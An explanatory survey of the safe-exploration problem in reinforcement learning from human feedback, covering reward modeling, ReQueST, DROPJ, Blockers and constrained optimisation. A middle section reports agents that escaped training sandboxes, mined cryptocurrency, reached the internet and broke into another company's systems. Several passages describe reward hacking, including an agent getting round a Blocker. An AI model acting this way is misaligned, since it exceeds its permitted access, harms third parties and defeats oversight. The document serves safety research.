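# Unacceptable outcomes during online reward modeling: the safe exploration problem

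## Why can feedback come too late?

Safe exploration is the machine learning problem of how a system can learn about an unfamiliar environment by trial and error without doing serious damage. It arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that chooses actions) tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Sometimes nobody has specified the reward in advance, and the agent has to learn it from a person's reactions. That person usually reacts to things the agent has already done, so the agent may take a catastrophic action before any feedback has taught it not to.

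Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) named this challenge "unacceptable outcomes" in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from the AI laboratory DeepMind. They listed it among five challenges that might keep reward modeling, their preferred training method, from working on complex real-world tasks.

### The reward-modeling loop

An Atari game comes with a score. Answering someone's email does not, and neither does running a business. In such tasks only the person the agent works for, the user, knows what counts as doing well, and the user may find it hard to spell out. Reward modeling fills the gap with a learned score. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts how much the user would approve of a state, an action or a stretch of behaviour. Training then goes round a loop:

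1. The agent acts. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses the next action, produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions.
2. The user judges some of that behaviour, for instance by scoring it or by picking the better of two trajectories.
3. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the user's judgments more closely.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions for which the reward model predicts a high reward, and the agent acts again.

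In practice, the agent and the reward model learn at the same time. Much of the method's appeal is that the user judges only a fraction of the agent's behavior, and the reward model scores the rest. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent can need weeks of real time to learn a single Atari game, so nobody could comment on every move.

The judgments in step 2 are online feedback, which means they are given during training and concern what the agent has just done. Feedback on behaviour that the agent has not itself carried out, such as a hypothetical scenario, is called off-policy feedback.

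### Outcomes that the agent must never produce

An unacceptable outcome is one so bad that the agent must never cause it, even while it is still learning. Leike and colleagues give several examples: a personal assistant could write an email it should never write, a robot could break its own hardware or injure someone nearby, and a cooking robot could use a poisonous ingredient. An agent that picks music has fewer ways to do damage than one that cleans a room.

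They see two difficulties in avoiding such outcomes. The first is exploration, because a complex task always has parts that the agent does not know yet, and it needs to learn which of them are unsafe without entering them. The second is robustness, because an agent that behaves well in familiar conditions may still cause a disaster when conditions change or when someone deliberately feeds it misleading inputs. For example, a cooking robot that has learned not to put drain cleaner in soup might still reach for it after somebody rearranges the shelves.

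Online feedback works poorly for safe exploration. It is "only reactive", as Leike and colleagues put it, because it depends on outcomes that have already occurred. To learn about poison from online feedback alone, the cook has to use it, and a user has to notice and object. The reward model then takes time to lower its prediction for poisoned dishes, and the policy changes only after further training, so the harm occurs before any correction.

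The authors' own overview of remedies reflects this. They match ten approaches to the five challenges, and five of the ten bear on either reward hacking (where the agent exploits flaws in its reward) or unacceptable outcomes:

| Approach | What it involves | Listed against reward hacking | Listed against unacceptable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | The user judges what the agent has just done | Yes | No |
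| Off-policy feedback | The user judges behaviour that the agent has not carried out | Yes | Yes |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The agent plans with a dynamics model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action | Yes | Yes |
| Side-constraints | Limits on behaviour apply separately from the reward, and no amount of reward can buy them off | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Developers search for inputs that fool the reward model or lead to disaster, and train on them | Yes | Yes |

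Of the five approaches, only online feedback is listed for reward hacking but not for unacceptable outcomes. The other four give the agent, or the people training it, some way to deal with a disaster before it happens. Off-policy feedback and planning work together. If an agent can imagine the result of an action, and its reward model scores imagined results correctly, it can reject the action without trying it. ReQueST, a later algorithm, builds on this combination, while work on blocking dangerous actions follows the side-constraints approach.

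The fourth column omits a remedy that later became important, which is for the agent to ask a mentor (a supervisor who shows it what to do) whenever it is unsure. Leike and colleagues mention deferring to a human under uncertainty estimates, but they list those estimates as a way to address other challenges: the amount of feedback, its distribution, and the gap between a correct reward and what the agent does.

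### How this differs from reward hacking

Unacceptable outcomes are different from reward hacking, though both end with an agent doing something its user hates. In reward hacking, the agent collects more reward than its designers intended by exploiting a loophole in the process that produces the reward. Leike and colleagues reproduce a clear example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the real game score plummeted. The model wrongly rewarded certain behaviour, and training steered the agent towards it.

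Online feedback is a reasonable way to deal with an agent that exploits flaws in its reward model. If the reward model keeps learning, the user can notice the behavior and rate it poorly, which corrects the reward model. In a video game, the agent only loses some points before the user notices.

An unacceptable outcome can happen because the reward model has no data about it, even when the agent isn't exploiting a loophole. Suppose an agent is making soup, and nobody has ever put poison in it. No user has judged a poisoned soup, so the reward model's prediction for one is extrapolated from ingredients like salt and pepper. The agent may add poison just because it hasn't tried it before. A single label might be enough to correct the reward model, but that label arrives after someone has eaten the soup.

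Reward hacking and unacceptable outcomes can coincide: exploiting a loophole in the reward may involve causing a catastrophe, which gives the agent an incentive to cause one. Remedies for the two problems still need different tests, because correcting the agent soon afterward can be enough for ordinary reward hacking, but even an immediate correction is too late for an unacceptable outcome.

### How much can go wrong before the first label?

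Some arithmetic helps here. The numbers are invented. Suppose that an assistant handles a company's email, and that at every step there is 1 chance in 10,000 that it does something ruinous, such as sending a client's confidential file to a competitor. Suppose also that the steps are independent and that the chance stays the same until a user labels such an event. The probability of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 steps is

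1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. After 30,000 steps it is 95%.

If the users label a random 1% of the assistant's behaviour, each catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of being labelled. On average, 100 catastrophes occur by the time a user labels one, including that one. This takes about a million steps, during which the users provide about 10,000 labels, nearly all for harmless emails. The number of catastrophes before a label varies widely, and the chance that a user has labelled at least one reaches 50% only at the 69th.

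More labelling lowers the average number of catastrophes, from 100 to 10 if users label 10% and to one if they label everything. The average cannot fall to zero, because on these assumptions the reward model learns about catastrophes only from labels on catastrophes that have happened.

Some of those assumptions are pessimistic. People tend to notice real disasters, so the client who lost the file will complain whether or not the email was in the random 1%. An agent could also ask for labels where its reward model is most uncertain, which Leike and colleagues recommend as a way to get timely feedback without too much labelling. Either change moves the figure from 100 towards one. For it to fall below one, the reward model has to learn about the catastrophe before it happens, most obviously by generalising from other feedback. A user who marks down a slightly indiscreet email, for example,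 may teach the model that a very indiscreet one is worse.

A reward model can sometimes generalise well enough to recognise a disaster it has never seen. The main question is how far to rely on this, since a model that generalised perfectly would never need to be shown one. Leike and colleagues were cautious, noting that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only for inputs that resemble their training data. They knew of no principled solution for other inputs. Catastrophes are rare almost by definition, so a reward model has the least data about them.

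### An older problem

Researchers worried about dangerous exploration well before anyone connected it to reward models. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) defined the field to include safety during learning as well as after deployment. They divided its methods into those that change what the agent optimises, by adding a safety factor to the usual sum of rewards, and those that change how it explores, by using outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

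A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, made safe exploration one of its main topics. Amodei and colleagues observed that common exploration rules take no account of danger. One picks an action at random now and then, and another treats whatever is unexplored as promising. Yet a little prior knowledge often helps a great deal. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer. Engineers can also write the precaution in by hand, as when a robot helicopter overrides its learned policy and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well as long as only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them. They doubted that anyone could list every failure beforehand for an agent running a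 power grid.

### Why not train in a simulator?

One response is to let the agent make its mistakes in simulation, where they do no harm. Most deep reinforcement learning research already trains agents this way, and Leike and colleagues grant that unacceptable outcomes do not exist there. If a simulated robot falls off a cliff, the experimenter restarts the program. An agent can cause a hundred catastrophes in simulation, collect labels for them, and learn to avoid them before it acts in the real world.

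Simulated exploration works as long as the mistakes stay in the simulation and the simulation resembles the real world closely enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommends it, but says that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary because no simulator captures every complex situation perfectly. The paper suggests learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in the real world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) notes that self-driving car companies advertise that they refine their algorithms with data from cars already on the road.

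Whether mistakes stay inside the training environment has become a practical question for AI agents that write and run code. These agents usually train in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted access to anything outside it. Unlike in a simulator, the agent runs real programs on real machines, and only the isolation contains the consequences.

That isolation failed during the training of ROME, a coding agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, says that during reinforcement learning the agent used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the team's network. Neither action was part of a task or needed to complete one. The report came out in December 2025, but the passage attracted wide attention only in March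 2026, when the head of another AI company pointed it out on social media, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

The alarm came from outside the training process, when a firewall run by Alibaba's cloud service flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team at first took it for an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several runs. The researchers did not link the traffic to the agent until they compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

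ROME is not an example of reward modeling. In the reinforcement learning stage that *Let It Flow* describes, the reward came from unit tests, which are automated checks that a program does what it should, rather than from a model of human feedback. The agent got a positive reward only if its work passed all of a task's tests. Those tests check only the finished program, so an episode could in principle include mining and still get that reward. The case therefore cannot show how well a reward model would have worked, but it does show that an agent did harmful things during training that its reward did not cover, and that people found out afterwards. The team's account does not give the number of episodes or compare the model's behaviour with its behaviour before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

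The team responded mainly with new training data. It sorted the incidents into categories, built a system that plants hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks, and produced example trajectories of the agent completing such tasks safely, for use in later training. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the team also tightened the restrictions on the model. *Let It Flow* describes network limits for each sandbox, but as a standing feature of the platform rather than a response to the incident. The example trajectories amount to off-policy teaching, since they show the agent safe behaviour it did not produce itself, but in ROME's case they came after the damage.

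OpenAI had similar trouble on a larger scale in 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in reinforcement learning runs in May and June got around the limits of their sandboxes and reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. Later that month, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI regards reward hacking as a main cause. It found that a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible had reinforced out-of-bounds probing. This was partly a different failure from the unacceptable outcomes that Leike and colleagues described, because the agents did get a signal about their behaviour, but it encouraged that behaviour.

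Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company stopped some of its training for two weeks and announced new protocols. The protocols soon failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on 20 September another model in training got out of its sandbox and onto the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The agent had been sending questions to a public chatbot, which is fairly mild, but it had well over two hours in which it could have done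 something worse.

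## Can a reward model learn about disasters from imagined behaviour?

Leike and colleagues proposed using a learned simulator, the dynamics model, to train the reward model before damage occurs. The simulator generates hypothetical scenes, and the reward model learns from the user's judgments of them. The agent then compares the predicted rewards of several plans before carrying one out.

The scheme depends on two learned models being right about situations that neither has data on. Leike and colleagues worried about the dynamics model in particular. If a cooking robot's dynamics model has learned only from ordinary kitchens, its video of a kitchen accident may omit important details or be too garbled for the user to judge. They suggested that feedback in words might be more practical, since people also learn about many dangers from stories.

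### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned the idea into an algorithm called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It starts with a dynamics model trained on recorded behaviour. The reward model then sorts each step of a trajectory into one of three classes (good, unsafe or neutral), and each class carries a fixed reward. In one task those rewards were 1, −10 and 0, so the predicted reward of a step was

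p(good) × 1 + p(unsafe) × (−10) + p(neutral) × 0.

A step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore scores −0.1, slightly worse than a neutral one. The probabilities are averages over an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same labels from different random starting points. Where the networks disagree, the reward model is uncertain.

To get labels, ReQueST composes trajectories from scratch and shows them to the user. It looks for four kinds:

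- trajectories on which the ensemble disagrees most, because a label there is likely to change the model;
- trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which expose behaviour that the model wrongly favours before an agent can exploit the mistake;
- trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger that ordinary behaviour rarely supplies;
- trajectories unlike any that the user has already labelled, which help early on, when the uncertainty estimates are still poor.

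Each kind has its own score, J(τ), for a trajectory τ. Maximising J alone can produce scenes that make no sense, so ReQueST maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) measures how likely the trajectory is according to the dynamics model, and λ is a number that the researchers choose. A large λ keeps the queries close to what could really happen. With λ at zero, the search ignores plausibility and goes straight for the most informative scene. The reward model trains again after each round of labels, until the user is satisfied with it. The finished agent then looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward, takes the first action and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

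Reddy and colleagues tested safety in a small 2D navigation task with a goal and a trap, using a program to simulate the user. The agent started in the corner far from the trap during training, but in the test it started in the opposite corner and had to get round the trap to reach the goal. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Two other methods asked for labels only on real behaviour in the training environment. That behaviour rarely reached the trap, so their reward models learned nothing about it, and the deployed agents failed 75% of the time.

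The gap is large, but the setup made the task easier. The researchers wrote the dynamics model by hand and set λ to zero. Each query was a single jump from the starting point to any position on the map, so the algorithm could query positions inside the trap without finding a route there. A position on a map is also never too garbled to label. The experiment is good evidence that labels on unvisited states can teach a reward model about danger, but it did not test whether a learned simulator can supply those states. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods.

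ReQueST also beat them in Car Racing, a video game seen from above, this time with a dynamics model learned from data. Unconstrained synthesis produced incomprehensible scenes, much as Leike and colleagues had feared, so the queries had to start from a real frame and follow the dynamics model. Leaving out the lowest-reward queries hurt performance the most. However, the agent lost only 1 point of reward for a step off the road and gained 10 for a new patch of road, so cutting a corner could increase its total reward. That is sensible for a racing game, but it makes leaving the road a poor stand-in for an unacceptable outcome.

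The data for the Car Racing simulator came from random driving. Random behaviour covers a wide range of situations, but some of them may be unsafe, and outside a game they could cause real harm. Reddy and colleagues argue that one dynamics model can serve many later tasks, so the harm from collecting the data is spread across them. This is a reasonable argument for minor damage, but it does not help with an outcome that must never happen. They also suggest training the dynamics model on safe demonstrations by experts.

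### Real people in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, took up that suggestion and also replaced the simulated user with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours steering an agent around a 3D arena, with instructions to explore widely but stay safe. A dynamics model trained on their recordings, about 10 million frames, learned to predict the agent's first-person view. People spent another 10 person-hours giving feedback on simulated clips through reward sketches, which are curves drawn with a mouse while watching a clip. The curve rises as the agent approaches an apple and drops to the minimum as soon as the agent gets too close to a hazard.

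The agent's task was to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that a button opens. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which received the true reward and a penalty for falling, learned to eat all three apples, but it fell more than 900 times even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them accidents by contractors while recording. The resulting agent ate about two apples on average, compared with about one for an agent that moved at random and fell in roughly half of its episodes.

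The recordings contained some falls, so the dynamics model could have learned about falling from them. To check this, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with an unsafe state, trained a new dynamics model, collected new sketches and trained new reward models. The agent's safety did not change significantly. In this task, the system needed views of the edge from nearby but not examples of a disaster, because the sketches penalised closeness as well as falling.

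Another version of the arena let agents tamper with the reward mechanism. The standard agent's reward depended on two red blocks and rose with the distance between them. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart and barely did the task. ReQueST's agent got its reward from the reward model instead and was the only agent that could do the task, though it had trouble avoiding the blocks in the smaller arenas.

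Some dangers have no nearby safe states that an agent could learn from. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where only an instant separates a safe grip from a broken cup. A team could record the robot dropping plastic cups and hope that the lesson carries over to porcelain. The agent might also stay so close to well-rewarded behaviour that it rarely opens its gripper, but this fails when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks did. The method also assumes that people can recognise an unsafe state, or at least a nearly unsafe one. Rahtz and colleagues thought this reasonable for the practical tasks of 2022, but were less sure about future AI systems, which might tamper in ways that nobody can spot.

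The simulator was the main weakness. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long simulations sometimes degenerated into jumbled colours. It was not accurate enough for the researchers to test a finished agent inside it, so they chose the reward model's settings by how well agents performed in the actual arena. Their count of training violations leaves out any falls during those trials (the standard agent's settings also came from trial runs). In a real kitchen, a team could not tune the robot this way without taking the risks that the method is meant to avoid. Planning was also slow. An episode that takes a human player 15 seconds took about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines working in parallel.

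### Letting the user play in the simulator

The user also has to wait while ReQueST searches for informative scenes. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) let the user find the scenes instead. In their method, DROPJ, the user plays the game inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, sometimes getting into trouble on purpose. The system cuts this play into short clips and shows them to the user in pairs. The user first says whether each clip is safe, and states a preference only if both are.

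The answers about safety serve as reasons for the preference, and they change the number that the reward model has to match:

| Clip A | Clip B | User's preference | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | A | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | B | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |

The target is a probability that the user prefers clip A. The reward model computes its own estimate from the total predicted rewards of the two clips, R(A) and R(B):

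P(A preferred) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Training moves this estimate towards the target. If both clips are safe and the user likes A better, the estimate matches the target of 0.75 when R(A) exceeds R(B) by ln 3, or about 1.1. If only A is safe, the target is 1, which no finite gap can reach, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Without the safety question, the target would be the same whether the losing clip showed a slightly slower drive or a drive across the grass.

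Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. Their proof is about how training pushes the reward model, and does not guarantee that the car stays on the road. The labels also don't record how unsafe a clip is, so two unsafe clips count as a tie even if one shows the car brushing the kerb and the other shows it taking a long detour across a field.

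The experiments used Car Racing again, this time with a real user. Answering DROPJ's 500 queries took about 66 minutes, a few minutes more than plain preferences. ReQueST's best model needed about 102 minutes of labelling, plus four hours of waiting while the computer composed the clips. DROPJ's car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, mainly because it slowed down for turns, but it scored less than the best of them. When a second person labelled the same clips, the resulting car scored about 2,100 and never touched the grass in its test drives. A standard agent with access to the true reward scored about 2,800, but it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

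Wrong answers did more harm when a pair included an unsafe clip. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still stayed almost entirely on the road. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the car remained somewhat safe at 10% errors but became unsafe beyond 15%. Excluding clips that either labeller skipped, the two labellers disagreed on only about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip. They both skipped 172 of 600 queries, some because the simulator had produced garbled scenes and others because the case was ambiguous.

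In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the researchers gave each hazard its own weight. Weighting potholes slightly lower than grass produced an agent that almost never left the road but hit more potholes, and the reverse weighting had the opposite effect. When they lowered the weight on collisions with other cars, the agent hit more potholes too, because collisions knocked it into them.

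DROPJ's training involves no unsafe states in the sense that the agent acts only in the simulator until training is finished. But Kazantzidis and colleagues say the simulator's own data should include past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers, and they deliberately included some unsafe driving in their 600 recorded episodes. For a cliff, they would treat the area near the edge as unsafe and record that.

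### Searching for rare failures

The training data of ReQueST or DROPJ includes a disaster only if the search or the player comes across it. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead looked for the failures of an agent that had already finished training. They found that random testing could miss catastrophic failures entirely, even with as much computation as the training had used. They therefore learned from weaker agents, including earlier versions of the same one, because these fail more often. They trained a network on those failures to predict which starting conditions are likely to cause another, and tested those conditions first.

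In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method found a failure with 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in one case and 3,100 times fewer in the other. DeepMind (2019) said it found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find. The same predictor helps to estimate how often the agent fails overall: testers sample risky conditions more heavily, then correct for the oversampling. The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same situations as weaker versions of it. It also needs a setting where failures do no harm, so for most real tasks it too would depend on a simulator. Leike and colleagues suggested that users review such failures and add them to the reward model's feedback.

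### Language models as simulators

Since then, large language models have offered a ready-made simulator for tasks on a computer. Their training text covers so much about websites and software that they can often describe what a click will do. WebDreamer, from *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), used a language model to simulate and score the results of possible actions on a website before taking one. *R-WoM* (2025) justifies such simulation with an argument familiar from safe exploration, that many actions on a computer are irreversible or hard to undo, which rules out simple trial and error.

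*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied this to safety. Before an agent acts, a language model predicts the action's immediate effect on the screen and its likely effect on the whole task, and lists any written safety rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent gets an explanation and has to propose another action. In one example, an agent changes a computer's main version of Python to get a project running. The project then runs, but other services that depend on the old version can break. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that operate phones.

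The written rules play the role of ReQueST's reward model and are close to the feedback in words that Leike and colleagues had suggested. Nobody has to depict a believable accident, because it can be named in a rule, but someone has to think of that rule. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, and up to 21.4% better task performance than with checks of the present state alone. One of the benchmarks, WASP, tests attacks that they class as immediate risks, so it is a weak test of long-range prediction.

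A broader comparison by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave less encouraging results. They tested four language models on office-style computer work and simulated household tasks. When the agents could consult forecasts but were free to ignore them, adherence to safety rules in the computer work fell for two models and rose slightly for the other two. When a bad forecast blocked the action, adherence rose for all four, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. In the household tasks, however, blocking raised the rate of confirmed safe success for one model and lowered it for three. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as acting without forecasts in the computer work, and about three times as many in the household tasks.

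The forecasts were weakest for dangerous actions, and they got worse further ahead. Most actions are harmless, so a model can be right most of the time and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Better forecasts may not be enough, though. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents forecasts checked in a sandbox, the agents still broke safety rules later in the task. Some of the safety gains also remained when the researchers deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from simply making the agent reconsider.

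## Can dangerous actions be blocked while the agent learns?

Predicting a disaster helps only if something then stops the agent. Leike and colleagues suggested learning side-constraints to do this. A second model, trained on human feedback much like the reward model, would rule out actions instead of scoring them.

They thought blocking an action could work better than a large penalty, because later rewards can make up for a penalty. Suppose the reward model takes off 100 points when an assistant sends a client's confidential file to a competitor, but the agent expects to gain 150 points from the same act. It expects to come out 50 points ahead, so it sends the file. A penalty of 1,000 points would deter it if the penalty were certain. But if the agent sees only a 10% chance of the penalty, the expected loss is 100 points, still less than the gain. Nobody knows in advance how much the agent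 might expect to gain, either. An agent that has found a flaw in its reward model may expect thousands of points for something worthless, and errors in its model of the world can raise that estimate further. Blocking the action works however much the agent expects to gain.

The main drawback, which Leike and colleagues acknowledge, is that people have to know which actions can lead to disaster. The danger is obvious when the action is adding drain cleaner to soup, but few people can tell which change to a company's network will bring it down. They suggest that other AI agents trained with reward modeling could help the user in such cases.

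### A person with a veto

A year earlier, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had given blocking a full test on Atari games. Their method is a case of a general scheme that Abel and colleagues set out in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In that scheme a person or program sits between the agent and its environment and can change what passes between them, whatever algorithm the agent uses. Saunders and colleagues applied it in three stages:

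1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The game pauses while the researchers train an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little.
3. The Blocker takes over and the game runs at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker never stops watching.

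Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers declared certain events to be:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

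Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Road Runner result is a fiftyfold improvement, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames.

The researchers also trained agents with a penalty for each catastrophe but no blocking after the first stage. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the most reward an agent could earn in a whole game, but the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched learning off, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 per game to 0.003, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing actions at random. A penalty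 can therefore fail even when it outweighs any possible reward, because the agent has to keep relearning it.

A Blocker can fail, as an early version did in Road Runner. By dying at the right moment, the agent can replay Level 1, where it scores more than on Level 2. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data presumably included few examples like this, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The Pong Blocker was more reliable, stopping every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for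 entering the forbidden zone.

A last-moment correction could avert all three catastrophes, but many real ones can't be averted that late. By the time a driver sees ice, for example, it may be too late to brake. The person also has to be quick enough to intervene, which rules out inherently fast tasks.

Labour was the bigger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimated the time a person has to spend as

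time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the human labour came to 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. The total was this low only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one in about 100,000 frames, and at that rate collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. "Trial without Error" estimates that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would take a year or more of labour, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. The paper concludes that its version of the method would not scale, and suggests training agents to seek out catastrophes early, while a human is there to block them.

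Robotics researchers still rely on people to take over when a robot gets into trouble. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), these operators generally have to watch the robot, decide when to step in and work out the correction. The paper's method gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the robot's policy, and keeps the person as a backup.

### A budget for harm

A Blocker judges one action at a time. Much of the research on constraints instead limits the harm that a policy does on average, using a framework called the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost as well as a reward; the cost might be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The agent's problem is then to

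maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is a budget that the designer chooses.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces an algorithm, CPO, meant to keep agents within the budget during training as well as afterwards. CPO gathers some experience and then considers only policies close to the current one, because the data is a poor guide to policies that behave very differently. From the nearby policies whose estimated cost fits the budget, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If a bad step has put the agent over budget and no nearby policy would bring it back under, the next step aims only to lower the cost.

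The estimates can be wrong, so the guarantee allows some overspending. The cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits how far the policy may move, γ is the discount factor (how much a step counts relative to the one before it), and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new choice of action makes in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so an ε of 0.1 already makes the guarantee empty.

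In tests on simulated robots, CPO did much better than this worst case and kept the cost close to the limit. The tests also showed how hard it is to choose a fixed penalty instead. A four-legged robot that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area behaved recklessly with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

CPO did worse in Safety Gym, a set of 18 harder environments from Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. Simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards, in a layout that changed every episode. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. CPO exceeded it in nearly all the environments, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations. Their version of CPO also left out a learned failure predictor used in the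 original CPO experiments. Simpler Lagrangian methods, which raise the penalty for unsafe steps when the agent is over the limit and lower it when the agent is under, mostly kept to the limit. By the end of training, their average excess over the limit was 2% to 3% of a standard unconstrained algorithm's, compared with 59% for CPO. But they earned only 24% to 33% of the unconstrained algorithm's reward, while CPO earned 78%.

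An agent that behaves well at the end of training may have behaved badly during it. In OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a comparison of safe learning algorithms, CPO and a Lagrangian method earned the highest rewards, but their violations fluctuated considerably during training, especially the Lagrangian method's.

An agent that always stayed within its budget could still cause unacceptable outcomes. A budget of 0.01 catastrophes per episode allows 100 of them in 10,000 episodes. A budget of zero would prohibit catastrophes, but the agent would then have to know what is dangerous before anything went wrong. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms that don't store past experience must keep having accidents to learn about them. Some variants of the framework limit the probability of a very costly episode, or the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. These come closer to what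 a user wants, but any probability above zero still allows a disaster.

### Staying inside the limits throughout training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set a stricter standard, requiring every policy that runs during training to meet the constraints, including policies the algorithm tries only to collect feedback. Their method, ZO-LBPG, learns only from binary human judgments, without a reward model. For a language model, people judge which of two responses is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single response is harmless enough.

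The margin of a policy is the amount by which its expected harmlessness exceeds the required level. ZO-LBPG maximises

V(θ) + η Σ log mᵢ(θ),

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, V is its expected helpfulness, mᵢ is its margin on constraint i, and η is a small positive number. The second term is a log barrier. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a very large negative number, so a policy close to a limit scores badly however helpful it is.

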